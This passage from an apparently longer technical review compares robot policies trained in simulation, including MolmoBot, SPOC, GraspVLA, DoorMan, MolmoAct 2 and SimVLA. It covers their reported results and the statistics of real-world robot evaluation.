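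Ai2's practice is normal for the field. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives 20 to 30 real trials as the typical number for comparing manipulation policies. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials a success rate was based on.

*RoboLab* (2026), which presents NVIDIA's simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task to distinguish policies whose success rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. With 100 trials on a single task, the margin of error is about 10 points for a success rate near 50%, and about 14 points for the difference between two policies. Detecting a true 10-point gain with 80% probability would take almost 400 trials per policy. That many trials are easy to run in a simulator but would take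 weeks on a real arm.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, warns that overlapping error bars in a chart don't prove that two policies are indistinguishable. For example, 13 and 22 successes out of 30 have error bars of roughly 26–61% and 58–89%, which overlap slightly. But the interval for the difference between them runs from about 6 to 54 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The Toyota researchers therefore tested each pair of policies directly.

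Better evaluation methods can reduce the number of real trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) introduces a test that lets evaluators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without increasing the risk of a false result. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test that fixes the number in advance. Evaluators could also distinguish policies sooner when they scored partial progress instead of only success or failure. In Ai2's picking test, recording whether the gripper reached the right object, closed on it and lifted it would have given more information from the same 30 attempts.

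## How other robot models combine simulated and real data

Ai2's ablations did not settle how much simulated variety helps a robot arm. Ai2's confidence in variety came from an earlier navigation project, where the evidence was clearer. Other teams had also trained robots to handle objects in simulation before MolmoBot, and some have since gone back to real demonstrations or combined them with simulated data.

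### SPOC and the value of many houses

In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a wheeled robot with one arm to find objects, pick them up, fetch them and visit every room in a house. They generated about 200,000 houses with ProcTHOR and used about 41,000 different objects. A planner that knew where everything was took the shortest path to each target, and the policy learned to imitate the planner from camera images.

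This was a risky choice of teacher, because a planner that is given the mug's location never has to search for it. In an earlier study, a policy trained on shortest paths found its target in 4.4% of simulated trials, compared with about 35% for one trained on human examples. SPOC still learned to look into rooms and turn back when the target wasn't there.

Ehsani and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of houses. They trained one policy on 100,000 episodes from 100 houses and another on the same number of episodes from 10,000 houses. In simulation, the policy trained on 10,000 houses found its target in 57.0% of trials, compared with 43.5% for the other. Each policy was tested on about 200 episodes, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

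Ai2 took the idea of using many houses from a task where they clearly mattered. In MolmoBot's ablation, by contrast, using more houses made little difference, perhaps because the arm only had to pick up nearby objects.

The image encoder made an even bigger difference. Replacing an older CLIP encoder with SigLIP raised the average success rate on the four tasks from 26.6% to 49.9%. SigLIP had learned from captioned images before any robot training, so part of SPOC's success, like MolmoBot's, came from data outside the simulator.

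The researchers ran 88 real-world trials with two versions of SPOC. The version that used only camera images had an average success rate of 39.5%, about 10 percentage points lower than in simulation. The version with a separate object detector reached 56.1%.

Neither version had learned to grasp. In simulation, SPOC only had to bring its gripper within 6 centimetres of an object, and on the real robot a separate program did the grasping. SPOC's zero-shot transfer therefore covered moving and reaching, but not physical contact. In the picking task, the image-only version got close enough in 66.7% of trials, but the robot picked up the object in only 46.7%.

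### GraspVLA: picking up named objects

Ten months before MolmoBot, *GraspVLA* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) described a model trained to pick up named objects without any real-robot demonstrations. The simulated dataset has a billion photorealistic frames of a Franka arm grasping 10,680 objects of 240 kinds. Generating it took 160 graphics processors 10 days, or 38,400 GPU-hours, about six times Ai2's figure for MolmoBot-Data.

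GraspVLA also learned from internet images during its robot training. Given an instruction, the model first predicts a box around the object, then a grasp, then the movement. Internet images contain no robot movements, but they can train the first step. The model can therefore find kinds of objects that never appeared in the simulated data, such as chargers and towels, and grasp them the way it learned to grasp other objects.

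On a real Franka arm, GraspVLA picked up the right object in 275 of 300 trials (91.7%), with up to three attempts per trial. The researchers varied the lighting, tablecloth, table height and surrounding objects. The test was still narrower than MolmoBot's, because the objects stayed within an area of 40 by 50 centimetres and the robot didn't have to place them anywhere.

Deng and colleagues also trained two versions of π0 on their simulated grasps. One started from the finished π0, which had already been trained on data from real robots, and the other started from π0's underlying image-and-text model, which had not.

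| Model | Kinds of object in the simulated data | Other kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| GraspVLA | 140 of 150 | 135 of 150 |
| π0 without real-robot pretraining | 120 of 150 | 56 of 150 |
| π0 with real-robot pretraining | 92 of 150 | 46 of 150 |

The π0 version without real-robot pretraining did better in all ten sets of tests. Deng and colleagues suggest that experience with many different robots may not be the best preparation for one task on one arm. The result is evidence against the need for real data, although it concerns only grasping. π0's architecture had therefore worked on a real arm without any real-robot data well before Ai2 trained MolmoBot-Pi0.

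All three models learned from the same simulated grasps, so that data can't explain GraspVLA's lead. In an ablation, a version that learned from the same simulated and internet data but predicted movements directly, without the intermediate steps, succeeded in 66.6% of trials with kinds of object that appeared in the simulated data and 53.3% with other kinds. Predicting a box first raised these rates to 80.0% and 76.7%, and predicting the grasp as well raised both to 93.3%.

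Similarly, the flagship MolmoBot model did much better than MolmoBot-Pi0 after learning from the same demonstrations. The flagship's backbone, Molmo2, had been trained to point at objects in images, which is close to drawing boxes around them. Both projects' results suggest that the benefit of simulated movements depends heavily on how well the model can connect them to what it learned from real images.

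Real demonstrations were still useful for teaching GraspVLA particular behaviors. It failed in all ten trials of picking up a mug without touching the inside, but succeeded in eight of ten after further training on real demonstrations of the task.

### ArticuBot: opening furniture

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 42,300 demonstrations for *ArticuBot* of a simulated Franka arm opening 322 pieces of furniture and appliances. Much like Ai2's scripts, their program chose a grip on the handle, planned the approach and moved the hand along the path that the hinge or slide allowed.

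The resulting policy opened 20 real cabinets, drawers, microwaves, ovens and fridges that were not in its training data, some in laboratories and others in ordinary kitchens and lounges. Every demonstration showed a Franka arm, but the policy also worked on a different arm with a mobile base because it outputs hand movements, which another program converts into joint angles. MolmoBot outputs joint positions, so it is harder to use on a different arm.

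ArticuBot avoids much of the visual sim-to-real gap. A separate pretrained model picks out the furniture, and the policy receives only a cloud of 3D points on the furniture's surface. Shadows and paint therefore affect it much less than they affect a policy that works from colour images, as MolmoBot does. ArticuBot is still better evidence that opening furniture can transfer from simulation, because Ai2 has published no real-world success rate for that skill.

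Wang and colleagues also compared several policy designs trained with randomly placed cameras. In simulation, one design did well when the camera was fixed but much worse when its position varied. Training with varied camera positions therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy can handle them, which is another reason to want an ablation of MolmoBot's cameras.

### DoorMan: a humanoid that opens doors

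In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a two-legged Unitree G1 robot to open doors and walk through them. Their policy, DoorMan, learned entirely in simulation, in three stages. First, a teacher policy learned by trial and error, using the exact position of the door and its handle. A student policy then learned to reproduce the teacher's movements from camera images. Finally, the student practised on its own and learned things the teacher had never needed, such as keeping the handle in view.

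In tests on real doors, an attempt succeeded if the robot got one metre past the door frame. DoorMan succeeded in 83% of attempts. People with more than three months of full-time experience steering robots succeeded in 80% with the same robot and the same program for controlling its body, and beginners succeeded in 60%. DoorMan was also faster than both groups.

DoorMan's 83% success rate is much higher than MolmoBot's two successes in nine trials, and it came three months earlier. The comparison is rough because DoorMan's figure includes doors that open away from the robot, while MolmoBot had to pull every door. Still, DoorMan's result shows that a policy trained entirely in simulation can open real doors reliably.

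If experienced human operators fail at one door in five, and are slow when they succeed, recordings of them are poor examples to imitate. For a robot that is hard to steer, simulation may produce better and cheaper demonstrations than human operators do.

Xue and colleagues also measured the effect of visual variety in training, which Ai2 has not done for MolmoBot. The table gives success rates in per cent, presumably from simulated doors with surfaces that the policy had not seen before:

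| Appearance in training | Push door with lever | Pull door with lever | Push door with bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Random plain colours, varied lighting | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| A tenth of the textures, varied lighting | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| All textures, fixed lighting | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| All textures, varied lighting | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 |

Varying the textures helped a great deal, and even plain colours provided most of the benefit. This fits Krishna's argument that variety matters more than photorealism. But a tenth of the textures worked almost as well as all of them, and the gains from adding more houses to MolmoBot's training may have shrunk in the same way.

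### How new MolmoBot's result was

| System | Published | Simulated training | Real task | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | December 2023 | About 200,000 houses | Finding and fetching objects | 56.1% with a separate detector |
| ArticuBot | March 2025 | 42,300 demonstrations | Opening furniture and appliances | Opened 20 unfamiliar objects |
| GraspVLA | May 2025 | A billion frames | Picking up a named object | 91.7% |
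| DoorMan | December 2025 | Trial and error, then imitation | Opening doors and walking through | 83% |
| MolmoBot | March 2026 | 1.7 million demonstrations | Pick-and-place; pulling doors open | 79.2%; 2 of 9 trials |

Deshpande and colleagues write that earlier manipulation policies trained on simulated data either needed further training for each task or were "limited to specific atomic tasks". The second description fits GraspVLA, ArticuBot and DoorMan, which each have one skill. But these systems had shown that zero-shot transfer was possible for tasks involving contact, so the belief that manipulation always needs some real-robot data was already hard to defend when Ai2 set out to challenge it.

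MolmoBot's main advance was its breadth. One policy followed instructions that named both an object and a destination, used ordinary colour images, and worked in four rooms, each with the external camera in a different place. Ai2 also tested it against models trained on data from real robots, whereas Deng and colleagues had trained all the models in their main comparison on simulated grasps. For doors and furniture, MolmoBot's published real-world results are weaker than those of earlier specialised systems.

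### Simulated pretraining followed by real data

Simulated data can also replace real data only in pretraining, the first and largest part of a robot model's training. In *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a VLA on simulated demonstrations and report that these alone matched the strongest dataset used to train the π models. Their data cover 70 tasks and four types of robot, and include far more skills than MolmoBot-Data.

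If this result holds up, a laboratory can pretrain a model without thousands of hours of real recordings, though it may still need some for each new task. Deshpande and colleagues list InternData-A1 among the projects that required task-specific post-training. They also cite it as an example of using synthetic data for "a small portion" of pretraining, which doesn't match the claim by Tian and colleagues that synthetic data was sufficient on its own.

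The order in which a model trains on simulated and real data may matter. In the GraspVLA experiment, π0 learned from real robots first and simulated grasps last, and the real data seemed to make it worse. If real demonstrations come last, they can correct the simulator's errors in friction or the arm's response, and no later simulated training can undo the correction. Nobody has trained one model in both orders and compared the results on a real arm.

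Another option is co-training, in which a policy learns from simulated and real demonstrations at the same time. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri et al., 2025) describes a recipe for this. In principle, the real demonstrations keep the policy accurate on the real robot, while the simulated ones add objects and rooms that nobody had to set up physically.

Co-training would be an obvious next experiment for MolmoBot, because the DROID dataset has real demonstrations on the same arm. Ai2 has come closest by fine-tuning π0.5 on MolmoBot-Data, but it has published only simulation results for that version.

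### MolmoAct 2: Ai2 returns to real demonstrations

Two months after announcing MolmoBot, Ai2 released MolmoAct 2, which learned its movements from real robots. Fang and colleagues describe these sources:

| Source | Robot | Demonstrations | Hours | Share of robot data in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recordings | Two YAM arms | 34,500 | 720 | 30% |
| Public recordings by 377 users | SO-100 and SO-101 | 38,059 | 184 | 30% |
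| Filtered DROID | Franka | 74,604 | about 330 | 30% |
| Older research datasets | Several | not listed | not listed | 10% |

The mixture contains no simulated robot demonstrations, so it does not include MolmoBot-Data. Ai2 later used simulated demonstrations to fine-tune versions of the model for simulated benchmarks.

Simulation also contributed before the robot training, when Ai2 trained the Molmo2 backbone on 3.3 million extra examples about space and objects, some of them questions about simulated scenes. A simulator can supply exact answers about distance and direction, which are hard to get from ordinary photographs. This training raised the backbone's average score on 13 tests of spatial reasoning from 46.8 to 63.8.

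Fang and colleagues say they made new recordings because they wanted a model for a pair of inexpensive YAM arms, and no public dataset had good two-armed demonstrations on that hardware. Existing datasets also had faults, such as long pauses in DROID and meaningless labels like "lerobot_test" in recordings shared by hobbyists.

The choice of tasks suggests that Ai2 also used teleoperation because its simulated generator can't make demonstrations with cloth or rope. The new recordings include folding clothes and untangling cables, tasks for which the institute had little alternative.

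The recordings took two months. Deshpande and colleagues assume that each usable hour takes three hours of work, so 720 hours of data require about 2,160 working hours, or roughly six full-time operators for those two months. The arms, cameras and stand cost less than $6,000. An institute like Ai2 can afford to collect real data on this scale, but the same operators would need about 16 months to match the length of MolmoBot-Data.

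In the real-world test on a Franka arm, MolmoAct 2 averaged 87.1%, far ahead of both MolmoBot and π0.5. MolmoAct 2's three main data sources total about 1,230 hours, less than a quarter of the length of MolmoBot-Data. But the comparison doesn't establish that an hour of real data is more useful than an hour of simulated data, because MolmoAct 2 also had a better-prepared backbone and a different training procedure. Ai2 could settle much of this question by training MolmoAct 2's architecture on MolmoBot-Data, since it has published both.

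In simulation, MolmoAct 2 scored well below MolmoBot, although its 20.6% on the MolmoBot benchmark was about twice π0.5's score. On the broader MolmoSpaces tasks, it averaged 37.7%, compared with 34.5% for π0.5. It was better than π0.5 at picking, placing and closing but much worse at opening furniture (9.5% against 22.7%).

Even with real demonstrations, MolmoAct 2 was unreliable at harder tasks. After fine-tuning on eight two-armed tasks, such as storing test tubes and making popcorn, it succeeded in about half of its real trials, 15 points better than the next-best model, OpenVLA-OFT. Cortex AI, a company that helped collect the training data and is listed among the authors' affiliations, also ran a test in which MolmoAct 2 scored 0.51 and π0.5 scored 0.32. Ai2 presents this test as third-party confirmation, but it was hardly independent.

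The researchers also changed the conditions in four of these tasks. The version of MolmoAct 2 with extra depth reasoning scored about 60% with new lighting or reworded instructions, but only 26% when objects were placed outside the positions used in training. Each figure comes from only about 20 trials, but the other models also did badly when objects were in unfamiliar positions.

A likely cause is that the fine-tuning data contained only three object arrangements per task. A person has to set up each additional arrangement by hand, whereas a simulator can produce thousands. Combining real demonstrations of a difficult movement with simulated changes in object position would be a sensible way to address this, at least for rigid objects.

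### SimVLA: mobile robots trained only in simulation

Baik and Lee's *SimVLA* (October 2026) follows up on MolmoBot's work on mobile manipulation. They note that Ai2 evaluated mobile manipulation in the real world on only one task, opening doors, and that performance was limited. Their policy learned 35 kitchen tasks entirely in simulation, including some in which the robot first has to search for an object.

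They combined three kinds of simulated data. The first was about 200,000 scripted demonstrations totaling 2,778 hours. These average 50 seconds, compared with 12 in MolmoBot-Data, because the robot has to move between places. The second was a million questions and answers about the scenes, such as where an object is or which step comes next. The simulator produced the correct answers automatically.

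For the third, Baik and Lee ran the partly trained policy in other simulated worlds, including MolmoSpaces, and recorded another 460 hours. These recordings contain situations the policy itself caused, such as stopping in an awkward place or missing a grasp, whereas Ai2's scripts add random errors to prepare a policy for its own mistakes.

Baik and Lee ran the real tests on Anubis, a two-armed robot on wheels, in a mock kitchen, a pantry and a home. They compared SimVLA with π0.5, which they had fine-tuned on either 50 or 200 real demonstrations per task from the mock kitchen. They mainly report task progress, the percentage of intermediate goals that the robot reached. A robot that finds and grasps a mug but drops it on the way to the sink gets credit for the first two steps, so these figures are higher than success rates would be.

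SimVLA averaged 54.4% and outperformed π0.5 with 50 demonstrations per task. With 200 per task, π0.5 reached 67.8% in the kitchen where its demonstrations were collected, but only 21.3% in the pantry and 29% in the home. SimVLA's results varied much less across the three places. The pantry test covered only three of the five tasks and the home test only two, so part of π0.5's drop could reflect the choice of tasks. Still, a drop this large suggests that the real demonstrations had prepared π0.5 mainly for one kitchen.

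The case for simulation on a mobile robot is probably clearest when the manufacturer doesn't know its customers' kitchens and so can't make recordings in them in advance. Varied simulated scenes are more useful then. If a robot will always work in the same kitchen, making 200 recordings per task there may be a better use of effort.

SimVLA's scripted demonstrations took place in only 100 generated houses, compared with about 94,200 for MolmoBot. The program varied the furniture, objects and materials, and the later recordings added scenes from other simulators. Still, the result suggests that a policy may not need training in tens of thousands of generated houses to work in a real one.

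The later recordings helped more with putting things in sinks and drawers than with pouring. Baik and Lee explain that pouring mainly requires variety in the objects, while the other tasks require variety in the surroundings. This supports Deshpande and colleagues' suggestion that houses matter more when a robot has to move around. But the recordings added both new scenes and examples of the policy's mistakes, and either could have helped.

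Baik and Lee also compared MolmoBot with a version of SimVLA trained without recordings from MolmoSpaces, using a simulated RB-Y1. MolmoBot did much worse in Baik and Lee's kitchens than in MolmoSpaces, while SimVLA's performance varied less between the two. MolmoBot failed every trial in which the target started out of view, which was predictable because Ai2 had left navigation out of the project and never trained the policy to search. Since the comparison was only in simulation, it doesn't show which policy would do better on a real RB-Y1.

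### ToyBlocks: a smaller simulated world

Ai2 still uses simulated demonstrations. On 6 November 2026 it released *ToyBlocks*, a simulated table with a robot arm and blocks. ToyBlocks has a single, deliberately simple setting, while MolmoSpaces has more than 200,000 scenes. Ai2 argues that simulated blocks can behave very much like real ones, but that nobody can model every object and interaction in an open-ended world well enough.

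In ToyBlocks, policies also learn by trial and error to push blocks across the table and flip them over. A planner then combines these skills into longer tasks, such as turning a block to find the letter on its hidden face. MolmoBot-Engine's scripts can't show a robot sliding or tipping an object because they start every demonstration with a grasp.

It is mainly a tool for experiments. Researchers can change the training data, repeat a test and trace the cause of a failure, which is difficult when every scene has a different room, object and camera. They could use it to run some of the ablations that MolmoBot lacks, such as comparing training with fixed and varied physics. The results would apply first to blocks, and researchers would still have to check them with mugs and drawers.
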